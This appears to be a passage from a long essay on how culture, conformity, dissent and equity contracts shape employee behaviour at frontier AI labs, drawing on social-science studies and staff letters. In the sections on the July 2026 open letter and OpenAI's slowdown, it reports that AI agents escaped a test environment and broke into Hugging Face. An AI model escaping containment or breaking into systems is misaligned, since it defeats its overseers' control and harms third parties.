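Dropping the commitment or star model was especially disruptive. The people who left also seem to have been disproportionately long-serving staff. For each aspect of the model that had changed, the share of staff with at least five years' service was between 4 and 5 percentage points lower, and the share with six months or less was about 5 points higher, even allowing for recent turnover. So changing the model pushes out the people who might have taught newcomers the old one.

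Hiring a new chief executive made no clear difference to turnover after accounting for the change of model. If anything, turnover after a change was slightly higher if the first chief executive stayed. Baron and colleagues speculate that a founder who changes the rules and stays in charge is a continuing reminder of how far the firm has strayed. The statistical support for this is weak, but the idea is relevant to Anthropic, whose founders all still had a say when it dropped its pledge on training in 2026.

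There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this study. The researchers could not date the changes, so in some firms high turnover may have come first and prompted a new model, although interviewees often described changes of culture as divisive and never described one as a response to turnover. Founders were also recalling intentions from several years earlier, and the firms were small, with a median of about 40 employees at the start of each year studied. A model of employment is also narrower than a mission, so a firm could keep hiring for fit and relying on peers while changing its purpose entirely.

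### The first six months

The researchers at Stanford compared whole firms, while *Enculturation Trajectories and Individual Attainment* (Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues, 2016) examines how individuals take on a culture. The study uses five years of internal email from a mid-sized American technology firm, 10.24 million messages among 601 employees. It measures each person's cultural fit month by month, by how closely the language of their emails matched that of the colleagues they corresponded with. Surveys can measure fit only every few months and depend on what people are willing to say about themselves.

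New hires who would later be dismissed, resign or stay were statistically indistinguishable on arrival. Those the firm later dismissed had low fit for the first third of their time there, and it then fell further. Those who later resigned adapted as well as those who stayed, but their fit peaked about halfway through their time at the firm and then declined. *Enculturation Trajectories*, the 2018 journal version, also reports that a fall in fit among people who had once adapted foreshadowed resignation.

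How quickly newcomers adapted mattered at least as much as how well they fit at the start. Those who began with low fit but adapted quickly over their first six months were less likely to be dismissed than those who began with high fit and adapted slowly. The firm worked hard to hire for cultural fit, but newcomers still varied enormously in how well their language matched their colleagues', which suggests that culture interviews may do less to ensure fit than some people expect.

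Srivastava and colleagues studied only one firm and are cautious about claiming causation. An employee who senses that a manager wants them gone may stop trying to sound like everyone else, so trouble at work may cause the difference in language. Employees can also match their colleagues' language without sharing their beliefs. A new employee can learn within weeks to write "race to the top" in the right places and still think it is a poor strategy.

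If rapid adaptation lasts about six months, 44% of Anthropic's staff are in that period at any moment, based on the median tenure of seven months calculated above, or 37% based on Kedrosky's figure of nine months. The firm in the email study had settled conventions for a newcomer to match. When two in five of a newcomer's colleagues are also in their first six months, the newcomer is matching a group whose conventions are still forming, and some of what looks like adaptation will be the group moving towards its recruits.

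### OpenAI: learning by joining in

French-Owen recounts that when he arrived in 2024 and asked about the plan for the next quarter, he was told there wasn't one, though there was by the time he left. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and others joined if the project looked promising. Three or four prototypes of Codex, the company's coding agent, were circulating before the company decided to launch one. In a company like this, newcomers learn mostly by seeing what others do without being stopped. When staff demand for company merchandise brought down the online shop, for example, somebody posted instructions for placing orders by sending data straight to its server.

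People also learned the unwritten rules about advancement by example. He said OpenAI had historically promoted people for having good ideas and carrying them out, and that being poor at presentations or office politics mattered less than it might elsewhere. New engineers on the Codex team would not have needed to be told that speed mattered. About 17 people built the product in seven weeks, working most nights until 11 or midnight, and five of them stayed up until four in the morning before the release.

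Newcomers also brought rules with them. French-Owen describes a very large number of engineers moving from Meta to OpenAI, and he often noticed Meta's habits in the infrastructure they built, including a rebuilt version of one of Meta's in-house database systems. The codebase also contained both code by Google veterans and throwaway notebooks by people who had just finished their doctorates, with no style guide covering all of it. The simple model predicts this for a company without a strong central influence. Programming conventions are fairly harmless, but people might also bring their assumptions about testing before a release or arguing with a manager.

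Secrecy limits what one team can learn from another. At OpenAI, French-Owen could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on. Staff communicated mainly through Slack, which the company split into several workspaces with different permissions. He sometimes read news about OpenAI in the press before the company had announced it internally. He also warns that there was "no single OpenAI experience". The longer people had been there, the more they tended to see it as a research laboratory or a non-profit for the public good. Few had been there long, so the people with that outlook were a shrinking minority of the staff, even if none of them had changed their minds.

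He is more reassuring about safety than the company's critics. Many people worked on it, though he saw more attention to practical risks, such as abuse, self-harm and help with biological weapons, than to a runaway growth of machine intelligence or AI that seeks power. He worked on a product and, by his own account, saw only a small part of the company. He also left on good terms, said he might go back, and thanked several executives by name. Still, he volunteered some unflattering details, and the programmer Willison (2025) wrote that he hadn't seen OpenAI's internal culture described in such detail anywhere else.

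First-hand accounts of how Google DeepMind teaches newcomers its norms are even harder to find. When Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023, it joined two groups with years of established habits, so many people were new to each other but not to the company. They also work inside a much larger firm with its own rules. French-Owen, judging Google from outside, thought OpenAI could still change direction very quickly for its size and that Google clearly could not. If he is right, that slowness may protect Google DeepMind's norms, good and bad, from the dilution its rivals face.

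### Anthropic: learning from the founder

At Anthropic, Dario Amodei does much of the teaching himself. When the company had 85 people, there was one founder for every 12 of them, and a new employee could learn the founders' views over lunch. With 5,000 people, there is one for every 700, so Amodei communicates with many employees at once. He told a podcast that he could no longer weigh in on every technical and product decision, so he concentrates on whether people like working there, whether the mission is clear and whether everyone is working toward the same goals. He spends a third or more of his time on these aspects of the company's culture.

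A large fraction of the company attends Dario Amodei's fortnightly talk, the "Dario Vision Quest", in person or by video, and he takes questions, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Between talks he answers employees' questions and posts his own thoughts in a Slack channel. Many of the posts are long and draw equally long replies, according to Founded's *Inside the $380 billion AI lab, hard decisions are discussed openly*, and the exchanges form an archive of the company's internal debates. New staff can read there how the company argued about a decision before they joined, which most newcomers elsewhere have to piece together from gossip.

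This might preserve a mission because a talk takes the speaker an hour whether 50 people hear it or 5,000, and everyone hears it directly, so it isn't distorted by being passed from one new hire to the next. In the simple model, Amodei is the fixed point. He says that he avoids "corpo speak" and is candid with staff about the company's problems, which may also help, since people are more likely to believe a leader who admits to problems. He judges that the company has done "an extraordinarily good job, even if not perfect" of holding together, though as its leader he has an interest in saying so.

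Amodei's talks, memos and essays have established a set of beliefs that people inside Anthropic treat as "obvious, urgent and righteous", according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). These include that AI which supersedes humans is inevitable, that the United States must limit China's development of AI, and that Claude might be conscious. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the company's ethos, several of them current or former employees. A former employee who left in 2026 described a pervasive feeling that it is responsible for Anthropic to acquire great power because it will use the power responsibly.

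The belief that superhuman AI is inevitable closes off more questions than the modest claim that Claude might be conscious, which closes off hardly any. Someone who takes inevitability for granted will think about how to build superhuman AI well but see little point in asking whether to build it, the question on which Anthropic's critics most disagree with the company. If the Post is right that staff treat inevitability as obvious, it has become the sort of assumption that Schein put at the core of a culture, and the talks helped to make it one.

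Amodei has at least been open with his staff about the risks. In a 2022 internal memo, which the Post found in court records, he put the chance that artificial general intelligence would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it at 20 to 30 percent. A leader who wanted only loyal enthusiasm would probably not have circulated that estimate. But employees can accept a founder's fears as uncritically as his hopes. If thousands of people take their estimate of the danger from the same memo, their agreement is not further evidence that the estimate is right.

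Preserving a mission through the founder's talks also makes one man's beliefs the standard. Talks that pass his convictions intact to thousands of newcomers will also pass on his mistakes and his changes of mind. Had Amodei decided in 2026 that the old pledge on training was essential, he could have used the talks to rally the company behind it. Since Anthropic dropped the pledge, they were an equally good way to explain why dropping it was right. How worrying this is depends on how much staff influence him in return. If long replies on Slack have sometimes made him reverse a decision, there should be examples in the archive, and the company could publish a few. If they never have, the exchanges mainly teach staff his views.

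### Strain at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders did not have to teach their first employees everything, because recruits from the AI safety community had already spent years among people who thought AI might be catastrophic and had learned how to argue about it. Researchers who study new employees call this learning before the first day anticipatory adjustment. As Anthropic hires more people from outside that community, it has to teach them these things itself.

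Insiders told Nolan of a struggle to keep Anthropic's safety-conscious culture as the company grew. New hires could dilute that culture even if no leader had betrayed anything. Some people Nolan reports on also ask whether Anthropic has already betrayed its founding principles, and the company's growth alone doesn't answer that question.

The outside community is also less available to teach new staff than it was. In the months before the company went public, some prominent figures in AI safety openly broke with it. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On the day trading began, more than 100 protesters stood outside the headquarters in San Francisco to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human involvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company two months earlier, spoke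 to them. An employee who started that week could hear the chief executive defend the company's strategy and protesters outside argue against it. This may be healthier than hearing only one side, if people inside feel able to discuss what they heard outside.

Going public may add to the strain. A founder in the Stanford study, whose biotechnology-instruments company had spent six years working towards its flotation, worried about what would motivate people once it was over and they could sell their shares. He did not think growth of 25 or 30% a year would excite anybody, and he was looking for a new goal. Anthropic has an advantage here because its stated purpose was never to reach the stock market. Kedrosky nevertheless argues that having so many recent hires puts pressure on any company that presents itself as mission-driven.

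Anthropic's spokesperson replied to Nolan that the company has tried to create "a race to the top on safety", showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. On the day of the flotation, Daniela Amodei similarly called Anthropic unusual, "some might say weird", and stressed its safety-first culture. Both statements describe what the leaders intend. The insiders questioned how far a staff that had grown past 5,000 still shared that intention, and they could be right even if the leaders are sincere. Anthropic could check by surveying employees anonymously about what they think the company would give up for safety, and comparing the answers of 2022 hires with those of people hired in the past six months.

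## Do employees keep their doubts to themselves?

Employees often keep their doubts to themselves, and psychologists and sociologists have several explanations. A person may defer to a group that seems sure of itself, misjudge what colleagues think, expect a bad reaction from the boss, or wait for someone else to speak first. Nearly all the research is on students and older industries, so it suggests hypotheses about AI companies but doesn't test them.

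### Asch and the value of one ally

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked groups of young men to say aloud, in turn, which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Only one man in each group was a real participant. The others worked for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer before the participant's turn. People who did the task alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 participants who faced a unanimous group went along with it on about 37% of those rounds, though a quarter of them never did.

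Asch then varied the group's size and unanimity. A single opponent had almost no effect, two produced errors in about 14% of answers, and three in about 32%, with little further increase for larger groups. The group's unanimity seems to have been largely what held people back. When one of Asch's helpers gave the right answer, participants made only a quarter as many errors. Errors fell to 9% even when a lone dissenter picked a line that was further off than the majority's.

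Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment in Switzerland and reported in 2023 that participants still got 33% of their answers wrong, or 25% when the researchers paid them for being right.

Matching lines is an odd model for judging AI risk, though, because anyone with good eyesight can see the right answer. Going along with a group that gets it wrong is therefore a mistake. Nobody can tell just by looking whether a new model is safe to train. If ten able colleagues have looked at the same test results and none is worried, a newcomer has good reason to be less worried, provided the ten formed their views independently.

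### Misjudging what colleagues think

Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students in the early 1990s how comfortable they were with drinking on campus, and how comfortable the average student was. Students typically rated the average student as more comfortable than themselves, which cannot be right for the student body as a whole. This is called pluralistic ignorance, where many people privately doubt something and each wrongly thinks the others do not. Over one term, the men's attitudes shifted towards the norm they had imagined, but the women's did not. Students who believed they were out of step also felt more alienated from the university, even though the gap was mostly imaginary.

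Pluralistic ignorance arises because people know their own doubts but judge others by what they do in public. Suppose seven people on a team of ten think a model needs another month of testing before release, but nobody says so. Each of the seven sees nine colleagues working on the launch and concludes that hardly anyone shares the worry. No manager has threatened anyone, and a secret ballot would have gone seven to three for the delay. Pluralistic ignorance is easier to correct than fear because people only need to find out what the others think.

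### Silence and safety at work

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in 2000 that silence can become a property of a whole organisation. In their account, managers who fear criticism, believe they know best and see agreement as a sign of health leave employees few ways to report bad news. Employees talk to each other and come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. The article was theoretical and presented no data of its own. In a follow-up study with Patricia Hewlin, they interviewed 40 employees, 34 of whom recalled at least one important issue they had felt unable to raise with a boss. The most common reason was fear that others would see them as negative or as troublemakers.

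Employees who think speaking up is dangerous look at what happens to critics, while those who think it is pointless look at whether criticism changes decisions. These two reasons for silence need separate treatment, because an employee who thinks speaking up is pointless may say nothing for years, even at a company that has never punished anyone.

Amy Edmondson defined psychological safety as a shared belief among team members that they can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking an awkward question. In her 1999 study of 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer, teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, and outside observers rated their performance higher. These were correlations, so success may also have made some teams feel safe.

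In an earlier study of hospital units, Edmondson found that units with better leadership and relationships reported more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. For the same reason, an AI company whose staff report many problems may be healthier than one whose staff report few. Edmondson also found large differences between teams under the same employer, so two researchers at a company of thousands can truthfully give opposite accounts of whether staff are free to object.

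Groupthink is better known than any of these ideas but has weaker support. The psychologist Irving Janis argued in 1972 that close-knit groups of policymakers suppress doubts to preserve their unity. He used this to explain failures such as the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. But he chose cases he already knew had ended badly. Experimenters have mostly failed to show that cohesion, which he considered the main cause, makes decisions worse, and few studies support the theory as a whole. Roderick Kramer, who re-examined the invasion in 1998 using newly released records, thought political calculation explained President Kennedy's decision better. Calling an AI company a case of groupthink therefore explains very little about it.

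### Waiting for others to go first

Even people who know that their colleagues agree may not want to speak first. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described this reluctance as a threshold, the number of others who must already have joined in before a person will. His main example was a riot, but the model works equally well for an open letter with public signatures.

If 100 employees have thresholds from 0 to 99, one at each number, all of them sign the letter. The person with threshold 0 signs alone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1, their two names are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the letter would end with one signature, because everyone else would need to see at least two. A reporter would describe a united workforce in the first case and a lone crank in the second, although 99 of the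 100 employees are the same.

The result does not depend on such a neat row of thresholds. Suppose the thresholds in a large company follow a bell curve with an average of 25% of staff and a standard deviation of σ percentage points. Once r% have signed, the percentage willing to sign is

100 × Φ((r − 25) / σ),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Signing stops when this percentage equals r. If σ is 12, it stops at about 4% of staff. If σ is 12.3, nearly everyone signs. No survey of employees' opinions could pick up so small a difference.

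If nobody is willing to sign second, an organiser can keep the names private and promise to publish the letter only if enough people sign. Suppose the minimum is three. In the example where the public letter failed, the two employees with threshold 2 can now sign safely, because their names will appear with two others or not at all. The employee who is willing to sign alone brings the total to three, so the letter is published and the remaining 97 sign in order of their thresholds.

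Let F(r) be the number of people who would sign a letter once r others have. Public signing continues only while F(r) is greater than r, the number who have signed so far. A private letter with a minimum of K signatures needs only that F(K − 1) is at least K, so it can succeed where a public letter would stall, and reveal agreement that already existed. If too few people sign, the doubters lose nothing, as long as the organiser keeps the list secret.

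The simple model includes only the number of people who have signed, but people also look at who has signed. Granovetter gave friends more weight than strangers, and at a company the chief executive's signature presumably carries more weight than either.

### The letter for Altman

The letter that OpenAI's staff wrote in November 2023 to get Altman back had about 500 signatures in the first news reports on the Monday after his dismissal, and more than 700 within a day or so. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted as a board member to dismiss Altman, also signed it and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

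Business Insider reported the following month, citing an unnamed employee, that a group of long-serving staff with a lot of equity had drafted the letter and phoned colleagues late that Sunday night to urge them to sign. A planned sale of employees' shares also depended on the outcome. Others saw the staff's response as a sign of devotion. Many employees posted the same sentence online, "OpenAI is nothing without its people," and Altman praised the staff on his return for standing by one another and the mission.

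Both accounts could be accurate about different people. The count is hard to interpret mainly because so few abstained. When nine in ten have signed, each missing name stands out, and an employee who privately thought the board had a point was in much the same position as the participant in Asch's unanimous group. The signatories also said only that they might leave, so nobody had to resign to keep their word. The first few hundred names are better evidence of conviction than the last 200, though some people presumably signed late only because they were asleep when the phone calls began.

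### Two accounts from inside Anthropic

Ivan Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, describes his time at the company between October 2022 and May 2023, when it had about forty people. At lunch, somebody remarked that they were all there because of existential risk, the danger that AI will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. A teammate answered that some of them just thought the technology was really cool. There was an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded, and the subject changed. This was a very mild sanction against the person who was less worried. Conformity pressure at a company founded on fear of AI can make people sound more frightened than they are.

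Vendrov's own doubts were about the work. He had expected to help set the strategy for beneficial uses of AI, but the company had already settled on uses such as automating customer support, which would bring in money for bigger models. He also did not see how its alignment research would scale. "I swallow my doubts," he writes of that November. He describes brilliant colleagues and leaders who were "very responsive to criticism", and he knew from experience that he liked his own grand theories too much. He gives no hint that he feared punishment. In December a friend told him that he was obviously unhappy at Anthropic, and he knew she was right. But he could not win any of the arguments at work, and decided that he needed better arguments.

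This is closer to deference than to fear, and a company proud of its debates may be especially prone to it. Early doubts are usually half-formed, so if only well-argued doubts count, people keep them to themselves. A simpler possibility is that Vendrov lost the arguments because he was wrong. He warns that he is recalling the gist of conversations from memory, was in a junior role, and remembers the intense moments best. He was also recovering from a break-up and a start-up that had burned him out. In a companion essay, *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026), he writes that a "fear-greed complex" paralysed him there and has since spread throughout the San Francisco Bay Area.

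Vendrov also remembers more direct pressure. Before he joined, a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity and mentioned that all the founders had done so. He could not tell whether the job depended on his answer, and he said yes.

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a team that built research infrastructure, and quit about three months before he published an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). The letter describes motivated reasoning, the habit of finding good arguments for what one would like to be true. Anthropic justifies building frontier models partly by saying that it does not trust others to lead. So the more kindly its staff think of OpenAI, he argues, the harder they find it to justify their own company's speed. People whose identity rests on altruism also find it very uncomfortable to think that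 their work may do harm. He writes that he did not appreciate the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left, even though he was already questioning the company's effect on the world.

Vendrov kept his doubts to himself. Zarkesh says he didn't fully form some of his until he had left and had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. According to Ifeng, a Chinese news site relaying Business Insider, he had called Anthropic's culture a "hive mind" while he still worked there. Amodei's usual defence is that safety advances at a leading developer eventually spread to the others.

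Zarkesh's theory also applies to him, since he gave up a job at Anthropic and so has a motive to conclude that leaving was right. He also now spends his time among outsiders, who may share biases of their own. His letter is more persuasive because it is generous to Anthropic. He credits the company with sincere founders, valuable research and real sacrifices for safety, and he thinks it could still do a great deal of good.

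### A thousand names

In February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter whose argument is close to Prentice and Miller's. The American government wanted AI companies to accept military terms that Anthropic had refused. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the signatories accused officials of exploiting each company's fear that its rivals would yield, a tactic they said could work only "if none of us know where the others stand".

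A much larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed in July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The letter warned that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that development. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge", meaning that people learn both that others share a view and that the others know it is shared.

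By the next morning the list had 1,134 verified names, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August, so more than five-sixths of those signatures were there within a day of the launch. The organisers probably gathered most of them before showing anyone the list, though the counts would look much the same if people had seen others' names and rushed to sign in the first few hours.

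Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count by company from the first evening.

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff | Company's public position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | Supported the letter; its chief executive signed |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | Supported the idea of pacing |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% | None from its official account |

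The shares are based on the number of people who named each company as their employer on LinkedIn, which was 10,473 for OpenAI. That looks high for a company that planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of the year. With 8,000, OpenAI's share would be 4.4%, still less than half of Anthropic's. The ranking matches how strongly each company supported the letter, as one would expect if employees follow their leaders. But Anthropic also hires more people who worry about AI, and that alone could produce the same order.

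Over 90% of the staff at each of these companies did not sign, so abstaining was unremarkable, unlike at OpenAI in 2023. This makes the signatures more credible as expressions of belief, but they are weaker evidence of dissent because some signatories were agreeing with their leaders. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and an Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with Dario Amodei. Signing may have taken more courage at Meta, where the chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed even though the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued on the same day that preaching AI doom and centralising control was the greater danger, Huxiu reports.

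The careful wording also made signing easier. The signatories neither asked anyone to slow down now nor spelled out the worst risks. Mowshowitz thinks this was the right compromise to get so many signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that a phrase like "address emerging risks" could mean a troublesome security problem to a reader and the end of civilisation to a signatory. If he is right, the 1,324 people who agreed on the wording may have had very different fears in mind.

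Some signatories went further and commented under their own names. When the list had 1,171 signatures, the site carried 76 such comments, about one for every 15. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow it down. His colleague Micah Carroll thought that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Comments like these, from current employees who work on the technology, are hard to reconcile with the idea that staff are too frightened to speak.

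### Coxon's resignation and the anonymous sources

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, did not speak publicly about his fears of AI until he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. He may well have spoken about them at work. He then accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and Fortune used the phrase in its headline, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Another Fortune report (2026) described employees speaking out and asking former colleagues whether they wanted to keep working on a technology that could end in catastrophe.

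Senior people largely agreed with him about the pace of development. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote that month that it was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", and quoted an essay in which Amodei called for the companies to pace frontier development. Fortune also reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought it risky to race towards AI that builds its own successors, and favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules.

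Coxon and Amodei agreed less about who was at fault. When the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei replied that Coxon had not mainly been expressing concerns about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this almost immediately. The account comes from *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* by Soares (2026), a severe critic of the company. If the account is fair, Amodei accepted the warning as applying to the industry but not to his own firm.

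In November, Axios reported on internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with them. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and some wanted them to stop training new models altogether. Employees with direct knowledge said they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

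OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that responsibility starts in training, and that the company may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

Two dozen sources are a tiny part of two companies that together have well over 10,000 people, and some of the sources may not be employees. Still, it is suggestive that more than a thousand people signed the July letter, which called competition dangerous, while the claim that the companies' own executives are out of touch was made anonymously. Fear of the boss would explain the anonymity, but so would a duty of confidentiality, since the sources were discussing unreleased models. Knowing whether the same people had said the same things to the executives in person would help distinguish the two explanations.

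### Does disagreement change decisions?

Open disagreement can be genuine and still have no effect. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described this happening during the Vietnam War and called it the domestication of dissenters. When George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued against escalation, his colleagues made him their resident devil's advocate. They invited his objections, heard him out politely and felt that they had considered the other side. Ball could feel that he had done his duty, but the war went on.

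Something similar could happen at a company whose chief executive already agrees that AI may be catastrophic. When a critic raises the danger, the chief executive can sincerely answer that he worries about it too. The critic then has to argue about what the company should do, which is harder because the usual reply is that a company that slows down alone will lose influence to one that cares less.

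OpenAI did change course in the summer of 2026. It paused model training after the Hugging Face break-in, as Altman acknowledged, and in August it slowed the release of its Astra model and brought in new safety practices. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company had found potentially critical cybersecurity risks in the model. A source in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers and attributed the wider change in thinking at the labs to the break-in. Within a few weeks, the break-in, the test results and the staff's alarm had all given OpenAI reason to slow down. The break-in was probably decisive, since researchers had been worried for years without getting a pause. Their repeated warnings may still have helped managers recognize the problem when it happened.

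The sequence of events at Anthropic is more favourable to the dissenters. In August the company said that a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. By late November, after Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's post, it had delayed training its next large model. Staff may have changed the leaders' minds. But the chief executive's signature in July suggests that he was already moving that way, and he may have encouraged his staff to speak rather than followed them.

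Laboratory work gives some reason to think that dissent can slowly succeed. In a 1969 experiment by Serge Moscovici and colleagues, groups of six people named the colour of blue slides. Two of the six were the experimenters' helpers, who called every slide green even though this was obviously wrong. The other four called about 8% of the slides green, compared with a fraction of 1% in groups without helpers. When the helpers called only some of the slides green, their influence almost vanished.

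Zarkesh, who spent most of two years at Anthropic, was disturbed by how high the bar seemed for any decision that might let the company fall behind, but he also counts the training delay and the transfer of many researchers to safety work as meaningful sacrifices. Vendrov's memoir suggests how staff could find the leaders open to criticism and still change little. In 2022 he could argue with the leaders about almost anything, but by his second month he had found that they had already made most of the decisions he was hired to help with.

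## What do pay and contracts make it cost to speak or leave?

Many employees of frontier AI companies earn more in shares than in salary. Their contracts determine when they own the shares, how they can sell them, and what they must sign when they leave. These terms can discourage employees from criticising the company even if every manager welcomes it.

### How ordinary terms deter criticism

Vesting is the schedule on which promised shares become the employee's property. American technology companies commonly spread a grant over four years and release nothing during the first, which is called the cliff. An engineer with a $4 million grant would own none of it after eleven months, $1 million after twelve and $2 million after two years. If she lost her job before the four years were up, she would lose whatever had not vested. Employers use vesting mainly to keep people from leaving, but it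 also gives staff a reason not to annoy whoever can fire them. That reason gets stronger as the company does well, because the unvested shares become worth more.

Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell. Staff usually have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets investors buy shares from employees. The company decides when to hold one, who may take part and how much each person may sell. CNBC reported in 2024 that OpenAI's recent tender offers had let current employees sell up to $10 million each but former employees only $2 million. OpenAI then promised both groups the same limit. Under the old rule, anyone with a large stake had a reason to stay on good terms with the company and, if possible, to keep working there.

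Severance is money that a company offers a departing employee, usually in return for giving up legal claims against it. The agreement may also include a non-disparagement clause, which forbids the employee from criticising the company. Someone who has just lost their income must decide, sometimes within days, whether the freedom to criticise is worth more to them than several months' pay. If the agreement must also stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether a former employee is silent because they have no complaints or because they were paid not to voice them.

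A non-compete clause bars people from working for a rival for some time after they leave. This can indirectly discourage employees from criticizing the company, because they have more to fear from being fired if they would then have to wait a year to join a competitor.

### What speaking might cost one engineer

Suppose the engineer with the $4 million grant is halfway through her four years, so that $2 million has vested and $2 million has not. She is thinking of publicly criticising a product launch. She puts the chance of dismissal, which would cost her the unvested shares, at 20%, and the chance of losing her vested shares at 10%. Her expected cost is

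0.20 × $2 million + 0.10 × $2 million = $0.6 million.

If her vested shares are safe, the expected cost is $0.4 million. Both figures depend on what she believes, so a clause that puts vested shares at risk can deter her even if the company never uses it.

The expected cost understates how much that clause matters to someone who can't afford to lose nearly everything. Suppose she has another $500,000 in savings, she would lose her vested shares only if the company also dismissed her, and each doubling of her wealth matters equally to her (economists call this logarithmic utility). Speaking would then be as bad for her as a certain loss of about $1.1 million, compared with about $0.5 million if her vested shares were safe. The clause therefore raises the expected cost by half but more than doubles the equivalent certain loss.

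Quitting costs more than speaking. If she resigns, she is certain to lose the unvested $2 million, which is five times her expected loss from speaking if her vested shares are safe. A new employer might make up some of the loss, though a regulator or a charity probably could not. A worried employee who wants to keep working on AI therefore loses much less by moving to a rival lab than by leaving the industry.

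### OpenAI's exit agreement

When they joined, OpenAI employees agreed to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their equity, including vested equity. A general release normally just waives legal claims, and few people seem to have thought much about the requirement. But the release OpenAI gave departing employees also contained a non-disparagement clause and a duty to keep the agreement secret. This language had been standard since 2019, according to Business Insider.

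Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign. He said the paperwork and his exchanges with the company made clear that he would lose his vested equity after 60 days. The New York Times later valued the equity at about $1.7 million, and he had described it as roughly 85% of his family's net worth. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more. He told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical, and by his account the company accepted his decision.

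On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) made the terms public in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. Piper reported that the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who declined to sign, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He had been unaware of the provision and apologised for it, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Piper then obtained company documents that raised doubts about whether he had been unaware. Altman's signature was reportedly on some of the papers that allowed the company to cancel equity, Gizmodo noted, along with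 those of the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and a former head of personnel. Executives sign many papers that lawyers prepare, so Altman may have signed without noticing the clause. But Kwon told staff that the team had caught the problem about a month earlier, so people at OpenAI knew of it around the time Kokotajlo left and well before Piper's article. Kwon said the delay in catching it was his fault.

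The documents also showed that some departing employees had seven days to sign and that OpenAI resisted at least two requests for more time, Business Insider reported. A week is very little time to find a lawyer who understands an unusual kind of equity.

Within a week of the first article, OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from existing ones, but not those whom the company had also promised not to criticise.

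Altman's statement that OpenAI never took anyone's vested equity may well be true, but the clause could still have kept people quiet. Few people would have risked their own vested equity to find out whether the company would enforce the clause. Kokotajlo did, and the company's promise not to cancel vested units covered him too.

Few revelations followed the release. In June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published a letter asking for a right to warn the public. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying news story was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. There may not have been much more to tell, but Platformer pointed to another explanation in the letter, that confidentiality agreements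 still prevented the signatories from saying more. OpenAI had dropped the ban on criticism but kept the ordinary duty of confidentiality, and convincing criticism of an AI lab often depends on confidential information.

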